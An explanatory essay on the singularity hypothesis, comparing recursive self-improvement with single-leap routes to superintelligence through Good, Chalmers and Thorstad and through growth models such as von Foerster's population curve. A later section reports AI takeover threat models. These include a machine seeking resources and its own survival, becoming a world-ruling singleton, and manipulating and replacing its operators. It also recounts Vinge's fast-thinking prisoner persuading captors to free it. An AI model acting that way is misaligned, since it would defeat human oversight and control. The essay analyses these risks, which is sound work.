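# Recursive self-improvement and single leaps as routes to superintelligence

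## What the singularity hypothesis claims and the two routes to it

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it fundamentally changes human history. In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or loses its meaning. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers traces the word's use for technology to a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann that Stanislaw Ulam described in 1958. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized it. The usual argument for the hypothesis comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Good's argument involves many rounds in which each machine builds a better one, while a rival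 account holds that one step, or a very few, would be enough to reach machines far beyond human ability.

### The three parts of the hypothesis

Writers use the word "singularity" for many different forecasts, so a critic must first specify which one is in dispute. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad does this with a scheme from Eden, Steinhart and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). In this scheme, a singularity hypothesis consists of a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

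In Thorstad's version of the hypothesis, the quantity that grows is the general intelligence of artificial agents. *The Technological Singularity* (Eden, 2016) lists other candidates, including computing power per dollar, economic output and energy use. The economist William Nordhaus put the threshold at economic growth of 20 percent a year, according to *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026). These are separate forecasts, and an economy could pass Nordhaus's threshold without any machine far surpassing people in intellect. Some critics doubt that general intelligence is a single thing, or that it can apply to machines. Thorstad assumes for the sake of argument that it is and that it can, and disputes only the claim about how it grows.

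The discontinuity is harder to define. Eden compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, because people could not foresee events after superintelligence arrives, just as an outside observer cannot see past the horizon. In Thorstad's more specific version, growth continues until artificial agents control what happens to humanity, whether the result is digital copies of everyone alive or human extinction.

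Reaching superintelligence would take a great deal of growth in intelligence. Chalmers uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whom Thorstad quotes, set their minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. There is no agreed scale for measuring intelligence this way, but a thousandfold gain is still a useful benchmark, and Thorstad uses it to compare rates of growth.

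Many people now use "singularity" in a weaker sense. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claimed that the singularity had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience of economists and bankers that its early stages had begun, in a lecture he published as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026). *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) describes the view among Silicon Valley's leaders as a belief that AI now drives change faster than people can keep up with. Chalmers had already distinguished this loose sense, rapid change with unpredictable consequences, from a moderate one, Good's intelligence explosion, and from a strict one in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The singularity could have arrived in the loose sense even if an intelligence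 explosion never happens.

### Shapes of growth

Whether growth counts as accelerating depends on how one measures its rate. Absolute growth is the amount a quantity gains per period, so a rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 3. Relative growth is the percentage gain, so a rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 4. Exponential growth, which adds a constant percentage per period, accelerates in absolute terms but is steady in relative terms.

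Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. Thorstad infers that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion, and notes that most authors have had something faster in mind. The inference is sound for growth of 2 percent a year but less so for a doubling every two years, since Chalmers requires only that superintelligence follow AI+ "within decades".

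The table follows five quantities for ten years. All of them start at 100.

| Shape | Rule | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Add 10 each year | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 |
| Exponential | Add 10 percent each year | 121 | 146 | 177 | 214 | 259 |
| Super-exponential | Add 10 percent in the first year, 20 in the second, 30 in the third, and so on | 132 | 240 | 577 | 1,764 | 6,704 |
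| Singular (hyperbolic) | Divide 1,000 by the number of years left until year 10 | 125 | 167 | 250 | 500 | Infinite |
| Logistic | Add 50 percent a year, times the unused share of a ceiling of 500 | 190 | 312 | 418 | 474 | 493 |

At year four the logistic quantity is the largest, although it will never pass 500. The hyperbolic quantity, which goes to infinity in year ten, is only a little ahead of the exponential one. A few years of data are therefore weak evidence of which curve a process is following. This matters because the singularity hypothesis requires growth to stay fast while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, and logistic growth can look explosive for a long time before it slows.

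The super-exponential and singular rows also differ because only singular growth reaches infinity in finite time. A quantity whose growth rate rises by ten percentage points every year will overtake every exponential, yet it has a finite value on every date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, stresses the distinction because in the equations economists commonly use for AI progress, anything faster than exponential reaches infinity on a fixed date. Real improvement comes in separate rounds, and Ord proves that singular growth then requires the length of a round to shrink rapidly towards zero. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The defensible claim is that a hyperbola might fit part of the path better than an exponential does.

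AI progress could take several of these shapes in turn. Ord sketches a case in which AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth becomes super-exponential while automation shortens each round of improvement, then returns to exponential growth at a faster rate once the rounds cannot get any shorter. Finally, it flattens as the systems near some limit.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly linear rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Ord points out that the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. This somewhat weakens Thorstad's argument, which cites linear Elo gains in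 chess and Go as evidence that intelligence lags far behind computing power. Defenders of the singularity hypothesis show equally little if they pick a scale on which progress looks exponential. Singular growth depends less on the choice of scale, because if a quantity reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building AI. People disagree about how strong or how complete the loop has to be. In a short research note, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, found three senses of the term in use. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, among others, apply it to any feedback from the abilities of models to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert, also an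 AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for full autonomy, where a system can design and develop its own successor without people. Clark's own usage varies, however. In a June 2026 newsletter, included in Cunningham's collection of definitions, he sets this "maximalist" version beside a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI laboratories.

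These senses do not always apply together. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, built a series of growth models in which fully automating AI research does not guarantee acceleration, because each discovery may be harder to make than the last. In the same models, acceleration can begin while people still do part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues avoid giving "recursive self-improvement" a technical meaning and instead ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", which would continue even if human labour and computing power stopped growing.

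Here "recursive self-improvement" is used broadly, for any loop of this kind, whether people do nearly all the work or none of it, and whether the gains speed up or die out. Ord uses the term in the same way. An "intelligence explosion" is the rapidly accelerating growth in machine intelligence that such a loop might produce. (Cunningham and colleagues reserve that term for abilities that reach infinity in finite time.) The broad definition of recursive self-improvement leaves open the disputed question of whether a loop would lead to an explosion. Evidence that AI helps with AI research shows that a loop exists, but not how strong it is. A loop might, for instance, make research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve. Ord notes that this would still fit a decade of progress into each year, with many of the same dangers as an explosion.

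### Many rounds or a single leap

On the sustained model, superintelligence comes from many rounds of improvement at a steady or rising pace, none of which has to be remarkable by itself. A hundred rounds that each add a little over 7 percent multiply to a thousandfold gain. If each round's percentage gain is instead 5 percent smaller than the one before (7 percent, then about 6.7 percent, and so on), the same hundred rounds multiply to only about a fourfold gain. Thorstad makes the general point that even a slight decline in research productivity, compounded over many cycles, greatly slows growth. Defenders of the sustained model therefore have to explain why returns would hold up, when research in other fields has tended to become harder as the easy discoveries ran out.

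*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, cautions that gains over a limited number of generations do not imply sustained acceleration, and that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next one shorter. The time one generation takes, which Ord calls the generation time, depends on what is being improved. Ord's examples range from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for better training methods, to decades for a successor to the machines that print computer chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if the rest stays the same.

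No particular level of ability guarantees an explosion, either. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), self-amplifying growth starts when a small improvement in AI's research ability adds more to future research productivity than the rising difficulty of further progress takes away. A very capable system could fail to meet this condition if the remaining problems were hard enough. Cunningham and colleagues expect the strength of the feedback to change over time, so growth could accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

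The single-leap model avoids most of this. In this model, one improvement, or a very few, takes AI from roughly human level or below to superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a single clever insight about software might be enough. If so, as Thorstad puts it, one programmer in a basement could start and finish the whole explosion. This would hardly be accelerating growth, since AI's capability would jump suddenly. The discontinuity in history would arrive without the long period of growth that Thorstad takes the hypothesis to require.

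An argument against one model therefore need not apply to the other. Thorstad concedes that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". The single-leap model requires one such jump to cover the entire distance to superintelligence, and its defender has to explain why one step would be so large. Thorstad objects that Bostrom raises only the possibility of such an insight and offers no evidence that it exists. That is a fair objection to Bostrom's text, but it does not rule out support from other evidence, such as past inventions or the evolution of the human brain.

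The two routes can also combine. A leap might stop well short of superintelligence but produce a system good enough at AI research to continue improving on its own. Bostrom also suggests that once the general reasoning of artificial agents passes some threshold, they might apply it to their own design, which would lead to a case like this. A slow loop of self-improvement could also come first and produce the insight behind the leap. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* cites recent analyses in which new paradigms and recursive improvement operate at the same time, alongside larger training runs and groups of AI systems working together.

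In a mixed account, the leap can be smaller because it only has to reach the point where the loop can sustain itself. Returns still have to hold up from there. In the example of a hundred equal rounds, a leap that multiplied ability tenfold would replace about thirty-three rounds and leave sixty-seven to the loop.

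## The argument in words, from I. J. Good in 1965 to David Chalmers in 2010

The idea that machines could build better machines in a runaway process is older than Good's 1965 paper. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced it to lectures that John von Neumann gave in 1949. Von Neumann held that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, but that above this level the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". In 1951 Alan Turing predicted that machines, once they could think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Good wrote in 1959 that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". The version that became famous was Good's, which made the explosion sound automatic, whereas von Neumann had made it depend on a threshold and a suitable arrangement.

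### Good's argument, step by step

Good (1965) spent only a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* on the intelligence explosion. Most of the paper is about how brains and machines might store meanings and recall facts. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". With the implicit steps filled in, the argument is as follows.

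1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. That second machine is a better designer than the first, so it can design a third that is better still, and so on.
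6. Each machine does what it is capable of doing.
7. So there will be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote down steps 1 to 3 and the conclusion. In 2010, Chalmers spelled out the steps in between. The reasoning in step 4 is that nothing people have built can be better than the best machine they can build, and an ultraintelligent machine can improve on that best machine.

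Even so, the conclusion does not follow. Steps 1 to 6 yield an endless series of machines, each better than the last, but a series can rise forever and still stay below a ceiling. The numbers 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on never reach 2. An explosion also requires that the gains do not shrink too quickly from round to round, and Good offered no reason to expect this. He declined to guess what principles the later machines would use, even though the later rounds are where gains might run out.

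Good also did not say how long each round would take. Suppose that every machine is 10 percent better than its predecessor and that the first round takes a year. If every later round also takes a year, a thousandfold gain takes 73 years. If each round takes 10 percent longer than the one before, the same gain takes about 10,500 years, and intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If each machine works 10 percent faster than the last, the rounds shorten, and infinitely many of them fit into eleven years. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff built a model based on shortening rounds.

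Good's definition also implicitly equates being clever with being good at designing machines. His ultraintelligent machine is a superb designer by definition, because it excels at everything. But later writers often start from a machine that merely beats people on some general measure of intelligence, and such a machine might still be a mediocre engineer. The definition also compares the machine with one person at a time. A large team with its own computers would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine, and a machine that outdid every member of that team might still design less well than the team as a whole. Running many copies of the machine could close this gap, but that is a further assumption.

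The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had remarked on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if people could build such a machine at all, then "at double the cost" they could probably build an ultraintelligent one. This takes AI from ordinary human ability to far beyond any human in one step, and recursive self-improvement starts only afterwards. Good's account is therefore partly a single-leap model, and he supported the leap only with the remark about cost.

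Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but it concerned when the intelligence explosion would begin, not what would happen afterward. He also wrote that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". As Gizmodo noted, writers who quote the passage usually leave out this condition, along with the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

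### Vinge, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil

Academics largely ignored Good's article, and for decades the idea appeared mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. Chalmers credits Yudkowsky with a taxonomy that places Good in an "intelligence explosion" school, Vinge in an "event horizon" school and Kurzweil in an "accelerating change" school.

In a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge forecast greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He was mainly interested in the limits of human foresight and control, so he put less weight on the mechanism than Good had. In one thought experiment, which Muehlhauser quotes, a prisoner thinks a million times faster than the captors. Vinge argued that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely find "helpful advice" that led the captors to open the door. The argument requires a very fast thinker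 but not a series of ever better machines.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made recursive self-improvement central to the argument again. In a 1996 essay that he later marked obsolete, he had forecast a singularity by 2021, largely from trends in computer hardware. By 2001 he was writing about "seed AI", a system designed to improve itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, explain that a seed AI increases its capacity to improve, whereas an ordinary learning program only gets better at its task. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveyed the programs that this idea inspired and their computational limits. He calls improvement within a fixed framework "weak" and improvement of the improving process itself "strong". Zhang and colleagues class virtually all of today's self-improving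 language models as weak.

A seed AI only has to be good at improving itself. It need not be as intelligent as a person, let alone ultraintelligent. This makes the loop easier to start than in Good's account, where the first machine must already surpass every person at every intellectual activity, but it also makes the whole argument depend on one skill. Chalmers accepts that a loop could in principle start far below the human level, but doubts that any system so limited could keep one going. The clearest candidate he finds for a system that could start the loop is humanity itself.

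Kurzweil bases his forecasts mainly on long-run trends in technology. They do not require a machine that designs its successor, although they are compatible with one. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly said that AI will be able to do everything a person can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. A billionfold gain is about thirty doublings, so if all of them fell between those two dates, intelligence would have to double roughly every six months. Such a forecast would most obviously fail if a trend slowed down. Good's argument would fail if better designers stopped producing proportionately better designs, which could happen even if every hardware trend continued on schedule.

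### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers restated the argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. His premises are that there will be AI (a machine at least as intelligent as an average person) before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++, or superintelligence, will follow soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

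Each premise holds only if there are no defeaters, Chalmers's term for things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest would count as a defeater. Diminishing returns would not, because they reduce the ability itself, so an opponent cannot treat them as an exception that Chalmers has already allowed for.

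Chalmers gives two arguments that AI will arrive. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. The step from AI to AI+ depends on an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain more accurately is not extendible either, since a perfect copy is no more intelligent than the original. Programming and machine learning are probably extendible.

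Chalmers uses Good's loop only in the last step of his argument. He calls the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator δ (delta), and supposes that every system in the series can create another that exceeds it by at least δ. If δ is a ratio, such as 1.1 for a gain of 10 percent, enough rounds will reach any level of intelligence. Forty-nine rounds at that ratio give a hundredfold gain, which is the figure Chalmers uses to illustrate superintelligence.

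The argument then depends on whether each system can create one that exceeds it by δ. Chalmers supports this with his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If one designer is r times as intelligent as another, its best creation is at least r times as intelligent as the other's. So if D(x) is the intelligence of the best system that a designer of intelligence x can create, the ratio D(x)/x never falls as x rises. If the ratio is 1.1 at the start, it is at least 1.1 in every later round, and the gains compound.

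Chalmers allows a defender to restrict the thesis to one kind of AI and to a limited number of rounds, as long as those rounds add up to superintelligence. If each round brings a 10 percent gain, a critic would have to show that returns fall off somewhere in the first forty-nine rounds, because a later collapse would come after superintelligence had been reached.

The timing has less support. Chalmers suggests that rounds after AI+ would be quick because the systems would run on much faster hardware than the brain. For forty-nine rounds to fit into thirty years, each must take a little over seven months. Faster hardware would shorten the thinking in each round, but it would do much less to speed up a slow experiment or the construction of a chip factory.

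### What happens when the gains shrink

Chalmers himself describes how the proportionality thesis might fail. A 10 percent increase in intelligence might yield only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, which might yield only 2.5 percent in the one after that. The table compares this case with two others, all starting with an intelligence of 100 and a first gain of 10 percent.

| Gains per round | After 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 50 rounds | 100 rounds |
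|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent every time | 110 | 121 | 161 | 259 | 673 | 11,739 | 1,378,061 |
| 10 points every time (10 percent, 9.1, 8.3, ...) | 110 | 120 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 600 | 1,100 |
| Half the previous percentage (10 percent, 5, 2.5, ...) | 110 | 115.5 | 120.6 | 121.3 | 121.4 | 121.4 | 121.4 |

Constant percentage gains compound without limit. Gains that halve each round approach a total of about 21 percent, nearly all of it in the first five rounds. In the middle row, the proportionality thesis also fails, but growth has no ceiling and reaches a hundredfold gain after 990 rounds. The thesis is therefore sufficient but not necessary for unlimited growth, so refuting it would show that growth slows but not that it stops.

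The middle row can also describe the same machines as the top row, measured on a logarithmic scale like the Elo scale for chess. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He asks for a measure that matches what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent". This is reasonable, but ordinary language is vague about how much more intelligent one mind is than another, so the proportionality thesis is vague too.

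In 2012 Chalmers responded to 26 commentaries on the paper that the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* had published. About seven of the commentators rejected the singularity outright, though he found that only three of those engaged with his arguments in detail. One of the three, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that a series of ever smaller increases would reach a limit, as in the bottom row of the table. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because every step must be at least as large as δ. This is logically correct, but it leaves open whether real systems would improve by that much at every step.

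Chalmers later said that the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. He also repeated a parody he had heard from a teacher at a talk in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'". Hardly anyone would believe this, although the reasoning has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suspects that it fails because a teacher who is 10 percent better need not produce pupils who are 10 percent better, and because the capacity of the human brain sets a limit. A designer of AI can change the "brain" itself, but that does not guarantee proportional returns.

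As a fallback, Chalmers argues that even if intelligence soon stopped rising, speed might continue to rise. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in the five years of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Such a being would be far beyond any person even if its individual thoughts were no better than a genius's. To fit five years into a second, it would have to think more than 150 million times as fast as people do, so the example depends on an enormous gain in speed rather than intelligence.

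### The Turing example and the burden of proof

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design ability is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed "nothing of importance". If small differences between designers lead to large differences between their designs, a 10 percent increase in intelligence might produce a next generation that is much more than 10 percent better.

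Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing. Early in a field, the easy discoveries are still available and nobody has yet run into shortages or bottlenecks. Sceptics can grant that returns were high in Turing's day, because they claim that returns fall later. In the table, for example, the three rows are identical after one round, and the top and middle rows differ by less than 1 percent after two rounds, though they end up more than a thousandfold apart. Supporting the thesis would require returns measured over many rounds, rather than one comparison from the 1930s or 1940s.

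Thorstad also argues that the example shifts between intelligence and design skill. He thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but far less able to design a computer. If so, design skill does not simply follow from intelligence, and the example counts against the thesis as Chalmers words it.

Chalmers anticipated this kind of objection. In a more general version of the argument, he replaces intelligence with any "self-amplifying" ability, meaning one that helps its owner create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming skill. For the result to matter, the ability must also be correlated with others that people care about, such as doing science. The general version is coherent and avoids the switch, but it loses the argument's only piece of evidence, because the Turing example doesn't support it. Thorstad points out that Turing's computers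 may have had no design skill, and that the gap between Turing and an average contemporary was not small.

Thorstad argues that the burden of proof lies with the defenders. An extraordinary claim has a low prior probability, meaning it is unlikely before one looks at the specific evidence for it, and a few suggestive considerations cannot make it credible. Suppose the prior probability of an intelligence explosion is 1 in 1,000, and someone finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The probability rises only to about 1 in 100. With a prior of 1 in 10, the same evidence would raise it to slightly more than one half.

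Much therefore depends on how unlikely the claim was to begin with, and Thorstad gives no number. He treats the hypothesis as requiring decades of exponential growth, or something faster such as the hyperbolic growth in Nick Bostrom's 2014 model. Chalmers's timetable is at the milder end of this range, since a hundredfold gain in thirty years is growth of about 17 percent a year. The number of transistors on a chip grew faster than that for half a century, although Thorstad denies that the intelligence of computers kept pace. The objection that the claim is extraordinary is strong against an explosion that takes days, but against Chalmers's version it also needs evidence that research returns fall, and it then rests mostly on that evidence.

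Chalmers claims only a prima facie case for an explosion, one that holds unless somebody finds a reason against it, and he lists the possible reasons himself. Intelligence might be close to an upper limit. People might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish, which he regards as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. A self-amplifying skill might be unrelated to anything important. People or machines might also choose not to build the next system, which Chalmers considers the most likely reason an explosion would not happen. He and Thorstad disagree more about who has the burden of proof than about what the possible obstacles are.

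### How arguments about existential risk came to rest on the explosion

An intelligence explosion would not necessarily be a disaster. The young Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to bring the singularity about sooner, because he believed it would solve many of the world's worst problems. *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) therefore treats the "explosion thesis" and the "unfriendliness thesis" as separate claims that each need their own defence.

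The best-known argument that joins them comes from Bostrom and from Yudkowsky's later work. Thorstad identifies three premises. The first is the singularity hypothesis. The second is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any goal, so a superintelligent machine need not share human values. The third is the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that machines with very different goals would have reason to seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that without serious precautions a superintelligent machine could soon destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

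The explosion supports this argument in two ways. If superintelligence arrives within days or months, the project that gets there first may leave all its rivals behind before they can react. Its machine could then become what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker in charge of the world. The explosion also explains how the machine would gain "cognitive superpowers" great enough to overcome human resistance. Without the explosion, the two theses about goals still hold, but they describe a machine with bad motives that might not be able to act on them.

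The usual reply is that a machine can be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. In 1970, Good responded to the suggestion that operators could simply switch off an ultraintelligent machine. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that the machine might recommend its own operators, ensure they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. This would take persuasion and patience, but the machine would not need to set off a series of ever better machines. More recent writers have tried to base the whole case for existential risk on such abilities. Joseph Carlsmith, for example, replaced Bostrom's superpowers with hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons.

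Thorstad commends these efforts but thinks they face problems that Bostrom and Yudkowsky avoided. If AI improves slowly, competing systems and governments have time to respond, so it is harder to see how one system would take control. It is also harder to see how AI without superpowers could cause a catastrophe as complete as extinction. Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that. And if the danger is distant, today's safety work may be of little use for future systems.

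Recent proponents have mostly stopped defending the fastest scenarios. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and "nearly as worrisome" for safety, and cite evidence from machine learning that strong growth is plausible. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* starts from a more sceptical position but reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that recursive self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities in a short time, and by enough to matter for safety.

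In an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad complains that defenders fall back on weaker versions of the argument whenever someone challenges them. The complaint is fair if they still draw conclusions that only the strong version supports, such as that one machine will rule the world. It has less force against someone who claims only that the people responsible for safety might be unable to keep up with a few years of unusually fast progress. A tenfold gain in ability might be enough for that, and it would take twenty-five rounds of 10 percent gains, about half as many as Chalmers needs for superintelligence.

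The hurdle about distant dangers depends on when growth starts as well as how fast it is. Slow growth from a low level would put the danger far in the future, but not if the systems were already good at hacking and persuasion. In that case, work on making them safe would have to start before any explosion.

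## Two models that reach infinity on a fixed date: world population in 1960 and computing in 1985

Good and Chalmers gave no equation for the level of intelligence at each date, but two other models of self-reinforcing growth did produce dates. In 1960 three engineers at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to the history of world population and found that it reached infinity in November 2026. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff calculated how soon computing power would become infinite once machines did the research that improves computers. Neither quantity can really become infinite, but the models show what kind of feedback makes growth accelerate. The population model's date has now passed, so its history also shows how a long acceleration can end.

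### A curve for the human population

Biologists usually expect growth to slow as a population gets larger. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each extra fly lowers the rate at which the others multiply, and their numbers level off in a logistic curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that people might be different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against the hazards of nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size. If N is the number of people and t is the year, their equation is

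dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

where a and k are constants. With an exponent of exactly 1, the population would grow exponentially. Any positive k makes the exponent larger than 1, and the percentage growth rate then rises as the population does.

To find the constants, von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the values that fitted best. The best value of k was 0.99, which makes the exponent almost exactly 2. Twice as many people therefore meant twice the percentage growth rate. The solution of the equation is

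N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula roughly divides 179 billion by the number of years left until late 2026, so the predicted population becomes infinite when no time is left. Each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. A doubling that starts in 1960 takes some 33 years, one that starts in 2016 takes five years, and one that starts at the beginning of 2026 takes five months.

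The 24 estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. The predicted date also seemed stable. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that, using the evidence available in their day, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Extended a million years into the past, the curve gives a plausible population of about 200,000. Extended further, it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, so it can only hold over a limited range.

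The exact day was partly a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), pointed out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years on either side, from spring 2021 to spring 2032. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) adds that von Foerster did not believe the population would explode. The 1960 paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady by keeping families to slightly more than two children. The fit is still striking and needs an explanation.

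### When growth left the curve

The table compares the formula with later estimates. The estimates up to 1990 are those the economist Michael Kremer used in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The last two come from the United Nations, as reported in DataReportal's *Digital 2026* and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

| Date | Formula (millions) | Estimate (millions) |
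|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 95 | 170 |
| 1000 | 187 | 265 |
| 1500 | 362 | 425 |
| 1800 | 833 | 900 |
| 1900 | 1,481 | 1,625 |
| 1960 | 2,792 | 3,019 |
| 1990 | 5,033 | 5,333 |
| November 2022 | 45,400 | 8,000 |
| July 2026 | 474,000 | 8,301 |

How well the formula fits the early rows depends partly on which historical estimates one trusts. For the year 1, the later estimate is almost twice the formula's value. At the dates shown from 1800 to 1990, the formula is between 6 and 9 percent too low.

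For more than thirty years after the paper appeared, world population stayed above its predictions. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. It then fell behind, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, dates the formula's failure to the 1990s. When the date arrived, the population was about 8.3 billion and growing by 0.83 percent a year.

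Around 1975, the growth rate dropped below the rate the formula requires, some two decades before the population itself fell behind. Growth had peaked in 1963 at a little over 2 percent a year (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*), and in Kremer's figures it averaged 1.9 percent in the 1970s and 1.8 percent in the 1980s. The formula requires a rate that keeps rising, from about 1.5 percent in 1963 to 1.9 percent in 1975 and 2.7 percent in 1990. In the two decades after 1975, anyone who looked only at the number of people would have thought the formula was working, although the process behind the growth had already changed.

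### Why population accelerated, and why it stopped

Von Foerster and colleagues had only a loose idea of why more people should lead to faster growth. Kremer supplied a mechanism, a loop with two links.

The first link is that more people produce more ideas. An invention takes the same effort to make however many people use it, and a population twice as large has twice as many potential inventors. If each person's chance of inventing something stays the same, doubling the population doubles the percentage rate at which technology improves. The second link is that better technology supports more people. For most of history, it made populations larger rather than richer, because whenever output rose, the population grew until income per person was back at its old level. Together, the links make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which gives the exponent of 2 reported in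 the 1960 paper.

Kremer tested this on estimates that go back a million years. Growth averaged less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from then until the year 1, and 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth. There were long interruptions. For example, the population was slightly smaller in 1400 than in 1200, after the Mongol conquests in China and the Black Death in Europe, but the acceleration then resumed.

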